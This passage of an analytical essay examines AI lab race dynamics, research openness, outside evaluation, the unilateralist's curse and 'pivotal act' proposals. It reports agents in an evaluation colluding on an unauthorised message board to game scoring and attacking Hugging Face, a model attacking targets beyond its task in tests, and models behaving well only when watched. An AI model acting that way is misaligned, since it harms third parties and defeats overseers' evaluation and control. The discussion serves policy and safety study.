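Gan names three things that would undermine this result: delays in publishing, research that laboratories keep private, and foreign rivals who use the findings. Even a short delay restores part of the race, because by his figures a three-month head start improves a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 25%.

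Both arguments can be right because they concern different amounts of openness. Bostrom imagined developers who share their algorithms but still compete to finish first, so their leads shrink but they still have a reason to race. In Gan's version, no developer can gain a private lead. An industry that moves from secrecy towards full publication might therefore become more dangerous before it becomes safer, and commercial developers are unlikely to publish everything.

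Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study what happens when firms hide their progress. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge grows steadily, but more slowly than a firm can develop at full speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can hold each other back without a contract if each keeps pace with safety knowledge and starts racing as soon as it sees the other race.

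Each firm sees only the models its rival has deployed. If a new model stays internal for a year, a firm that breaks an understanding to hold back gets a year's head start before the other can react. How quickly the firms would notice a breach makes no difference when the risk of disaster is low, because they race anyway, or when it is high enough that they hold back regardless. At risks in between, they hold back only if they would notice a breach soon enough.

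Some invented numbers in their formula show how much the delay can matter. Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 60% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 55%. Suppose also that firms discount the future at 10% a year and that safety advances at half of full speed. If getting ahead of safety carries a 5% annual rate of disaster, the firms can sustain restraint if models stay hidden for no more than about 13 months. If the rate is 3%, the limit is less than three months. OpenAI probably had GPT-3 for seven months before announcing it, which is within the first limit but well beyond the second.

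This result favours openness about progress, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing about rivals' progress often made the race more dangerous. The teams in that model choose a level of safety once and can't respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take more risks. Real developers can respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic on this point. But it also assumes that a hidden AI system does no harm until its owner deploys it, which wasn't true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July while they were still being tested.

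In the model, evaluators inside AI companies would serve a second purpose if they could tell rivals how far each company had got without revealing its methods. This would shorten the delay without giving away much of anyone's lead.

### Why developers still publish

Even selfish developers have reasons to publish in a race. Researchers want others to see their work because this builds their reputation with colleagues and future employers. Bostrom thought this motive was strongest among the most capable young researchers, whom every developer wants to hire. In a post for AI Impacts, Asya Bergal worried that companies would go on publishing because secrecy makes it harder to recruit, and that a great many people might become able to build unsafe AGI before anyone could build a safe one.

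Reputation with customers and governments also matters. Forethought suggests that competing developers may publish technical safety work to look more responsible than each other. Publishing also gets the work tested for free, since outsiders look for mistakes and try to improve on it.

Some companies profit from publishing because they sell something people use alongside the published work. Nvidia's free software for training large models, for instance, gives people another reason to buy its chips.

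Developers can also influence the rules that will bind them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) notes that recent policy documents, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, explicitly treat peer-reviewed research as evidence for governance. Regulators may therefore adopt a test that a developer publishes, and a developer is unlikely to propose one that its own models fail.

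Developers in a race have more reason to publish some kinds of information than others. An impressive method attracts recruits, and a reassuring test result pleases regulators, but an accident report does neither. Developers could therefore go on publishing many papers while leaving out the findings that outsiders most need.

### Sharing among a handful

When only a few developers are near the front, they can share findings privately. Connecting every pair takes three channels for three developers and 45 for ten. They can also trade findings, which removes the leader's problem in the publication example. Suppose the leader and its rival each have a different method that halves the risk, so both start at 5%. If swapping methods leaves their chances of winning at 60% and 40%, the risk falls to 2.5% whoever wins. Both are better off, even if neither cares whether the other succeeds.

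*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that laboratories should work together on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Such projects would have to comply with antitrust law, as Askell and colleagues noted, because companies that meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices.

A private swap of safety methods doesn't help developers outside the group. In 2026, at least six of them were less than a year behind the leaders, and their models would still have the same faults. Outside researchers also couldn't check whether the methods worked, so a few companies could share a mistaken belief about safety as easily as a sound one. Forethought similarly argues that with fewer projects, fewer people have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Companies that depend on each other's findings might also hesitate to criticise each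 other in public.

Outsiders may already be seeing less of developers' research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some evidence of a broad decline in public AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. It also found that company research dominated citations in work on safety and reliability. Citations measure influence rather than quality, and a company can publish less for reasons other than secrecy. But if the companies that produce the most influential safety research publish less of it, other researchers will have trouble replacing it.

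Outsiders also have trouble checking what developers do publish. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, researchers in most of machine learning expect more disclosure for more important claims, but among safety claims about the most advanced models, the more important ones often come with less. The paper proposes that NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, set standards for such claims. That would improve the papers developers submit, but a conference can't require them to submit anything.

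*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Its four-level scale separates openness about evidence from openness about capabilities. At one level, a developer lets vetted researchers repeat a study using its model's parameters, prompts or test records, under terms that keep this material private. At another, the developer registers that it is withholding something and why, then releases the material once the risk has fallen. Outsiders would then at least know that the evidence existed. Their trust in it would depend on who chose the vetted researchers, because a developer that picks its own checkers still controls what everyone else learns.

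## What developers have shared, and what outsiders did with it

In 2018, MIRI and OpenAI each announced that it expected to publish less. MIRI, which worked mostly on theory, stopped publishing by default that year. OpenAI still published most of its research and cut back more gradually.

### MIRI's closed research

In its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI said it would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the research as "deconfusion", meaning finding concepts clear enough to state the alignment problem precisely.

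Soares gave two analogies for what might happen if MIRI succeeded. The first was interval arithmetic, in which a computer works out a lower and an upper bound for each result instead of a single number. This makes the result more trustworthy but the calculation no faster. If MIRI's ideas turned out like that, he thought it should spread them as widely as possible. The second was probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but which researchers relied on when they discovered the methods that can. Ideas of that kind might help other people build a dangerous AI, perhaps many years later. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind an idea would be, so he favoured long delays.

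He also reported that researchers avoided certain lines of thought when they expected to publish, because they hadn't had time to consider where those lines might lead. They said they could think more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. He doubted that outsiders were missing much, since hardly anyone in machine learning used MIRI's existing theories. But he accepted that the policy would make it harder to work with the few outsiders who studied the same problems, and called this a real cost.

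Soares thought that this sort of clarity often came from small communities, a view that supports the single-group route. His example was electromagnetism, where most scientists didn't need to read Michael Faraday's journals because they could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce the subject to a few equations. But Maxwell was forty years younger and worked elsewhere, and he could build on Faraday's experiments because Faraday had published them.

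Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* that the closed research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The research had aimed to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than today's machine learning. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the project.

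Outsiders can't settle the question either, because they haven't seen the research. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure, since nobody who published had solved alignment by 2020 either. But if the theory had a flaw, outside researchers were best placed to spot it, and the policy shut them out. MIRI did release other work that year, including Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when none of the hypotheses under consideration is true.

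Money was also a constraint. MIRI expected to spend just over $7.4 million in 2020, less than Rethink Priorities' central estimate of the cost of GPT-3's final training run alone. An organisation of that size could hope to build AGI first only if its theory made such training runs unnecessary.

MIRI has since given up on the route. Malo Bourgon, who became its chief executive in 2023, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. This was a call for a broad collective effort from a group that had once summed up its mission as "just go do it". MIRI's reversal is weak evidence about what a rich, careful company could do alone, since MIRI never trained a frontier model,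 but it is better evidence about the cheaper plan of having a few theorists work out alignment in private.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI made a more selective promise in its 2018 Charter. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing" but to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. OpenAI first had to act on that promise ten months later.

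OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) described GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs after training on 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI withheld the full model because it worried about malicious uses, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". At first it released only a version with 124 million parameters, about a twelfth of the full size, without the training data. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as allowing time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

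OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months. In August 2019, before the full release, two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling replicated the full model. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated it, some of which also chose a staged release. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released by then.

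The delay therefore gave OpenAI about six months before outsiders had an equivalent model. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway. When it announced the largest version in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The test depended on everyone else holding back too. Stability AI had even less time when it tried something similar in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the model's parameters 12 days after the company began offering access to it on its own computers.

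In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successively stronger models so that society can adjust to each one. The worry probably was misplaced, since GPT-2 wrote too badly to be of much use to a propagandist. But developers have to decide without hindsight, and a false alarm over GPT-2 is little evidence of whether the next alarm will be false.

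Outsiders used GPT-2's parameters to study how language models work internally, and it became a standard model for this research because it was free, small and reasonably competent. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how its smallest version completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the correct answer, "Mary", to 26 of the model's attention heads, components that move information between words. Having the parameters let them switch off parts of the model or swap their outputs and see what changed.

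Nobody outside OpenAI could do that with GPT-3, which the company offered only through an interface where customers sent in text and got text back. This let OpenAI watch for misuse, cut people off and charge for access. Researchers could still test what GPT-3 did, and they knew a good deal about how OpenAI had made it, because the paper gave the model's size, design and sources of training data.

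OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing the "competitive landscape" and safety. It does include test results and a long account of the model's risks, so the company still shared some of what the Charter had promised. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, told The Verge in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* (2023) that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition but would become more important. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

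His ranking makes it hard to take the safety explanation at face value. A developer will withhold the same details whether it wants to protect its lead or keep a dangerous method out of circulation, so outsiders can rarely tell which motive it has.

### How much the companies publish

Google published the transformer, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had become much more careful about publishing research. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that generative AI papers the company considered strategic now faced a six-month embargo, and that they had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. Six months is long enough to train a model with a new method before rivals read about it.

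The newspaper's report relies on unnamed sources, and some of it is disputed. One claim was that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to the company replied that it regularly published papers on security flaws and didn't block them. The report's main claim is more credible because it fits the earlier fall in DeepMind's public research.

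*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. That is between two and three a month for the three companies combined.

The subjects were uneven. Delaney and colleagues picked out three on which the companies had published little or nothing and seemed unlikely to gain much more reason to work:

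- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them
- the safety of many AI systems acting together
- designs that would be safe from the start

They were too pessimistic about the first, because Anthropic has since published several such experiments. The second looks more important now than it did in 2024, because hundreds of agents acting together carried out the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. But a count of papers can't show how much the companies knew about that danger. The companies may have good reasons to keep some safety work private, for instance when it describes how they protect their models from thieves.

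In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. IBM got 95 in the 2025 edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happened after they released a model.

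Part of that fall comes from changes to the index, which added new questions in 2025 and covered xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. So the averages don't show that a typical company became 18 points less open in a year. The index also gives credit for many things that have little to do with whether a model is aligned, such as information about training data. A company could score low and still tell outsiders what they most need to know about a dangerous model, although nothing suggests that xAI did so.

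### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Both published their results on 27 August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Claude models in most of the tests. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were much more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. In OpenAI's tests of whether models make up facts, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused much less often but got more answers wrong.

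A developer working alone might have missed the significance of that last result. Counting only false statements rewards a model that keeps refusing to answer, and counting only useful answers rewards one that guesses. Each company had probably tuned its tests to the faults it already worried about, so running them on an unfamiliar model also checked the tests themselves.

The companies shared very little that a rival could build with. Neither handed over parameters or training methods, and both sets of models were already on sale. Earlier that month, Wired had reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, while promising to keep access open for safety testing. Companies can evidently examine each other's products despite business disputes. But because the exercise covered released models, it could not show what either company had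 in training.

### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI published more about its accidents and its progress than it had in years, although Hugging Face was the first to disclose, in July, that it had been attacked. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, alongside separate reports by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems.

METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. A developer that had heard only about a break-in might have strengthened the outer boundary of its test environment, but METR's account also gives it a reason to check whether its agents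 can communicate with each other.

If the law requires a company to report safety incidents, disclosure doesn't depend on a victim speaking first. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda*, published in June, supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois that emphasise public reporting of safety incidents and of tests for catastrophic risks. Such laws reduce the disadvantage an honest developer faces when it reports, because its rivals must report too.

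In September, OpenAI also published measurements of its own research. It found evidence that writing code and running experiments were both getting faster, but warned that such figures were easier to collect than to interpret.

In November it released something that, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, leading laboratories usually treat as a trade secret. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th one a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, then

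log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A perfect prediction would give 0. Raising e to the power of minus the log-perplexity gives the probability that the model typically assigned to the correct token, in the sense of a geometric mean. On the usual assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, its figures work out as follows:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
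|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |

The steps look small for such large differences in ability. Pachocki admitted that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI suggested using the measure to set common limits on development, but the disclosure is also informative in itself, because it covers models before the company has trained them to chat or reason.

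Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In a separate statement, OpenAI complained that it increasingly had to make serious safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. It hoped others would reciprocate.

Outsiders quickly found limits in the data. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same score although they came out nearly three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but mostly through reasoning and other later training that perplexity doesn't capture. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Some were also concerned that OpenAI hadn't corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of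 the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but couldn't rule it out.

Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's perplexity results, because OpenAI measures perplexity on its own private code. Microsoft was an exception because it had access to OpenAI's test data and split text into tokens the same way. With OpenAI's permission, it reported a score of 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said this was in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To make such comparisons, other companies would first have to agree on a common text and a measure that doesn't depend on how each of them splits it into tokens.

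Anthropic had published no equivalent when Mowshowitz wrote, and he called on it to publish one. He also saw a legal obstacle. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and the quiet period after the sale lasted until 14 December. Shareholders might sue if it released an important number that it had left out of its offering document. A stock-market listing normally makes a company disclose more, but it can also discourage voluntary disclosure.

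### What outsiders add

Much of what outsiders contribute is a second opinion on a developer's claims. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic twice in 2026, disputing the company's evidence on automated research in one review and its figure for the trend in capabilities in the other. People who read only Anthropic's documents would not have known that either was in doubt.

AISI tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, in a fully simulated environment and without OpenAI's safeguards against hacking. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked to (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. These results suggest that the newer model was more likely to exceed its instructions, but they don't show how often the released product would do so. AISI published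 the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. An outside test can therefore help a developer before release but become public too late to affect that release.

A second team of testers helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a developer's staff miss 20% of a model's serious faults and an outside team misses 30%. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, both teams miss only 6% of the faults. If the outsiders also miss everything the staff miss, that figure is 20%. It therefore matters who picks the testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommended in 2021 that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model. If the developer decided, it could choose people who think as it does, and auditors might fear losing access next time if they published something unflattering.

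A serious objection to relying on small outside groups for more than testing is that most of them lack the chips and model access needed to find out whether an alignment method works. Researchers have to try the method on models similar to the ones that will need it, and sometimes have to train a misaligned model for the purpose. On this view, a small group can at best publish an idea and hope that a large laboratory tries it, and the group's members would have more influence if they worked at such a laboratory.

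The research on GPT-2 partly answers this objection, because some questions about how models work don't require the newest one. Open-weight models less than a year behind the frontier now allow much more ambitious experiments than GPT-2 did. Large laboratories also tend to concentrate on methods that have already worked for them, which leaves unusual ideas to outsiders. The objection is stronger for faults that appear only in the most capable models. If a new model is better at detecting when it is being tested, a method that worked on last year's open-weight model may fail on it, and outsiders won't find out unless the developer gives them access.

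AI may now widen the gap. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research themselves, fixed ten alignment failures. Anthropic also asked 28 human researchers for ideas on seven of these failures, but cautioned against treating the results as a direct comparison of humans and AI. Supplying an idea is a smaller job than developing and testing a fix, so comparing the two could easily be unfair to either side.

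The study doesn't show which approach is better, but it makes relying on a single group look somewhat more practical. A developer without enough alignment researchers could run more copies of its model instead, without showing its methods to anyone. Small groups would find it harder to keep up because they can't afford as many copies and may not have access to the strongest models.

But somebody has to notice a failure before an automated researcher can fix it. The hardest failures to notice are those in which a model behaves well only while people are watching, and a developer working alone would use its own models to look for them. A thousand copies of one model can search much faster than 28 people, but they are likely to share the same blind spots. If the model is misaligned, it might also have a reason to leave some faults in place.

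## Whether one safe project would be enough

Even if one developer finds the hidden faults in its models and builds a safe AGI, other developers can still build an unsafe one. The safe AGI protects people from that only if its owner uses it to stop the others, or to limit the harm they can do, before they catch up. In 2026 the closest followers were only months behind.

### When many people can build AGI

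Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, described a scenario in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She thought it particularly likely under four conditions, and only some of them hold now:

| Condition | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI | Probably holds. OpenAI was able to build GPT-6.1 Astra but not to make it stay reliably within its authorised scope. |
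| Software limits progress more than computing power does | Doesn't hold for today's methods. Developers need ever more chips to stay near the front, and five companies own most of them. |
| Individuals' computing power grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is a more straightforward extension of existing methods than safe AGI | Uncertain. A consumer graphics card can run a model as good as last year's best, but nobody can train a frontier model on one. |
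| Organisations can't keep software secret for long, so nobody gets a considerable lead | Mostly holds. OpenAI and DeepMind have each kept a model secret for months, but several rivals are less than a year behind the leaders. |

The full scenario is therefore unlikely as long as training takes so many chips. If today's followers stayed as far behind the leader as they are now, about nine companies would have AGI within a year of the first one. That number would grow as training got cheaper. Suppose the first AGI costs $1 billion to train (an invented figure), and the cost of replicating it falls as quickly as it did for GPT-3 between 2020 and 2022. Replicating it would cost about $140 million after two years, $20 million after four and less than $3 million after six. The first developer would have months to deal with its richest rivals and several years to deal with everyone else.

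Bergal also mentioned a scenario in which somebody builds safe AGI first, but it can't protect people from the unsafe AGI that soon follows. This scenario fits 2026 better because it requires only one careless rival.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even a well-meaning rival could do harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that well-meaning groups who each decide for themselves will take harmful steps too often, because some overestimate the benefits and it takes only one to act. In the 1850s, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so, thinking a few would do little harm.

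Suppose each of n groups wrongly judges a dangerous step safe with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one group takes the step is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each group independently has a 5% chance of misjudging a dangerous step, the chance that at least one group does so is 5% with one group, 14% with three and 40% with ten. Having a single project doesn't entirely remove this risk, because a project that faces ten separate dangerous steps also has a 40% chance of misjudging at least one.

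Groups are much less likely to take a harmful step if they share their evidence. Bostrom and colleagues consider a step whose true value is −1, when each group's estimate of that value is typically off by 1. Each group has a 16% chance of thinking the step is worthwhile, so with four groups the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%. If the four averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the chance would be about 2%. But developers may not want to share what they know, and the evidence may be dangerous to spread. People also disagree even when they have seen the same evidence.

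Groups that can't talk to each other can instead raise their own standards for acting. A group's decision matters most when all the others have decided against the step, so a group that is about to act should suspect that it is mistaken. In one of the paper's examples, a group alone should act whenever it expects any benefit. With two groups, each should require an expected benefit of at least 0.54 on the example's scale, and with four, at least 1. A developer in a race is unlikely to follow this stricter standard.

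They can also agree to follow a majority vote. This works well if their mistakes are independent, but AI developers use similar methods and read the same papers. The next table keeps p at 5% and compares independent mistakes with a case where half of that 5% comes from a mistake that all the groups share.

| Groups | Each decides alone, independent mistakes | Each decides alone, half shared | Majority vote, independent mistakes | Majority vote, half shared |
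|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | under 0.001% | 2.5% |

Shared mistakes make it less likely that one group goes ahead alone, but they also make voting much less useful. Adding more similar developers to the vote cannot bring the risk below 2.5%. An evaluator who works differently from all of them could help more than several extra votes.

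*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the case for conformity, and the 2016 paper by Bostrom and colleagues concedes that the historical support is unclear. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, though most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones. The objection is a good reason not to silence an employee who wants to reveal a danger, but it is a weaker defence of building AGI alone, because people may not be able to undo a mistake.

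### Pulling far ahead

The first developer might try to make the others irrelevant by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how AGI could produce such a lead. If the AGI improves itself quickly enough, its owners will have a system far beyond human ability while their rivals are still working on AGI. The owners might then build an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and prevent rival projects by sabotage, persuasion or force.

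Forethought calls this speculative. It depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long it stays fast, and how much progress the project can make without outside suppliers.

A lead of months could be enough in principle. If AGI makes its owner's research ten times as fast and the nearest rival is six months behind, the owner does five years' worth of research before the rival has AGI. If research only doubles in speed, the owner does one year's worth, which is unlikely to let it disarm anyone.

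A project would still have to turn even five years' worth of research into machines, and factories take time to build. Others would also notice. A company's own government can watch it and take it over by force, which is why Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up ruling the world. Foreign governments could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. A project with a six-month lead would therefore have to gain overwhelming power before any of these governments reacted.

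### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky's proposal is narrower, since the developer only has to stop others from building unsafe AGI. He calls a step that would do this a "pivotal act". *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, uses the term for good events that decide the outcome or make success drastically more likely.

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) argues that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the big developers held back, they would only postpone the danger, because chips and algorithms would keep improving until weaker groups could build AGI too. A developer can't solve this by building a weak, harmless system, because that wouldn't stop the others.

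His usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of how powerful an AGI would have to be. He believes that an AGI too weak to be dangerous couldn't perform any pivotal act, so by his argument, an AGI that is safe only because it is limited doesn't count as success. An AGI that can find and destroy chips all over the world can also do enormous harm, so its builders would have to align a very dangerous system on the first attempt.

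Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, agrees that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably cause a catastrophe. But he rejects the conclusion that the first developer should use its AGI to shut them down. His main objection is that such a plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out:

- Other organisations won't trust a group that means to attack them, and won't work with it.
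- The group has to hire people who accept the plan, and as it grows they will start to suspect each other of disloyalty.
- Once the group has a powerful system, its members will feel pressure to use it quickly, before somebody can stop them.
- Rivals who hear of the plan will fear for their property and even their safety, so they will race harder and take more risks.

The last effect fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If the lead is 0.2 and fear of sabotage raises the enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety drops from 50% to 25%. The plan depends on the first AGI being safe, but it can make that less likely.

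Critch also thinks advocates of a pivotal act wrongly assume that the developer must do everything itself. It could instead show outsiders what its systems can do and let them regulate the technology. He supports developing ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, but doesn't want AGI companies to control them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), he gives the example of an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet combined with devices that disable computers running rogue AI. Several countries and companies could each build a part.

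Yudkowsky replied under that post that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another reader made a similar point about Critch's first post, writing that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. This reader thought that people who favour a pivotal act mostly do so because they don't expect global institutions to listen.

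A reply on the Alignment Forum distinguishes a project that does no harm from one that makes the world safer. Early in the pandemic, American regulators prevented harm from faulty Covid tests by blocking them, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Giving up pivotal acts might likewise make each AI project less dangerous without protecting anyone from other projects.

The gentler plan may also take too long. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it took about two months for Amodei to call for a joint slowdown and for OpenAI to match Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators. That is quick for a change of policy, and it supports Critch's belief that a demonstration can move people to act. But OpenAI had still only made a promise, and two months was a large part of any developer's lead.

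But a lead of months is also too short for a pivotal act. The developer would have to test its AGI, give it access to the outside world and reach every rival before the first of them caught up. The computer worm Stuxnet had one type of target, Iran's uranium centrifuges, and destroyed perhaps a tenth of them. A pivotal act would have to do far better against many kinds of hardware, including chips in storage, and a partial success could start a war. Several developers might also have AGI at about the same time. Each would have to judge whether its own was safe enough to use, and the unilateralist's curse would apply to that decision too.

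### Strengthening defences

One reader asked Critch why the leading project couldn't protect people without shutting anyone down. The reader suggested that it could develop vaccines against engineered viruses, help rivals reach compromises, and threaten to shut down any AI that attacked people. It might also earn more than its rivals and so extend its lead peacefully. But the reader admitted that safety takes time, so a careful leader might fall behind.

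Building defences suits a project with a short lead, because each repaired computer or stock of medicine does some good even if the work is unfinished when the next AGI appears. But an AI can design a defence much faster than people can put it in place. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. A six-month lead might be long enough to fix a lot of software, but probably not to protect people against a new disease.

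Threats are also of limited use. They may stop a developer that wants to attack somebody, but a developer that wrongly believes its AGI is safe isn't planning an attack. At best, the prospect of punishment would make it check more carefully.

Defence becomes harder as AGI spreads. If defences have a 99% chance of stopping each attack, and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with ten attacks and 63% with a hundred. Defences might therefore hold while a few companies have AGI but fail in Bergal's scenario, unless they improve faster than the number of attackers grows.

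### Handing AGI to governments

The first developer could instead give up control. Forethought mentions publishing the model's parameters or giving them to political leaders. Publishing them would prevent one group from keeping all the power, but it would also give AGI to anyone who wants to remove the safeguards. That would bring about much of what Bergal feared.

Political leaders have more authority than a company to decide for others, and more power to enforce their decisions. They could close unsafe projects in their own country by law, but they would need an agreement or force to close projects abroad. Four of the six developers closest behind the leading three in June 2026 were Chinese. A government with the only AGI might also use it against its own citizens.

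The transfer could take only days. The government would then have to attack rival projects, defend against them or negotiate, all within the same few months. Forethought expects a government to step in anyway if a private company gets this far, and worries that it would set up the resulting project in haste. Countries left out might steal the model, cut corners on safety or bomb the data centres. A handover would be more likely to work if the developer and its government had agreed on the terms before AGI existed, and had something to offer the countries outside.

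### If success is the danger

All these options assume that the safe project will use its power well. *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) questions this assumption. It compares a single successful AGI project to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over the rest of the world and corrupts people who want to use it for good. The essay is deliberately one-sided, and Cotton-Barratt accepts that a single project may be the best choice, partly because many projects may find it hard to agree on high safety standards.

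His first complaint is that if the project can take over the world, every other person and country lives at its mercy, whatever it does. He considers this bad even if the project is kind to them, just as slavery is bad under a kind master. He contrasts such power with persuading people to share one's values or selling them something they want, which they can refuse.

Cotton-Barratt also doubts that the project would stay kind. He thinks people behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. Someone with enough power can ignore those reactions, and hears less criticism because people are afraid to offer it. Ambitious people will try to take charge of such an organisation, and those willing to act badly may have an advantage. Even a well-meaning owner has a reason to keep control, since they can give power away later but may not be able to get it back.

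This applies particularly to the pivotal act, because a developer that had just shut down every other AI project would have no competitors to restrain it and might honestly believe that giving up its AGI was too dangerous.

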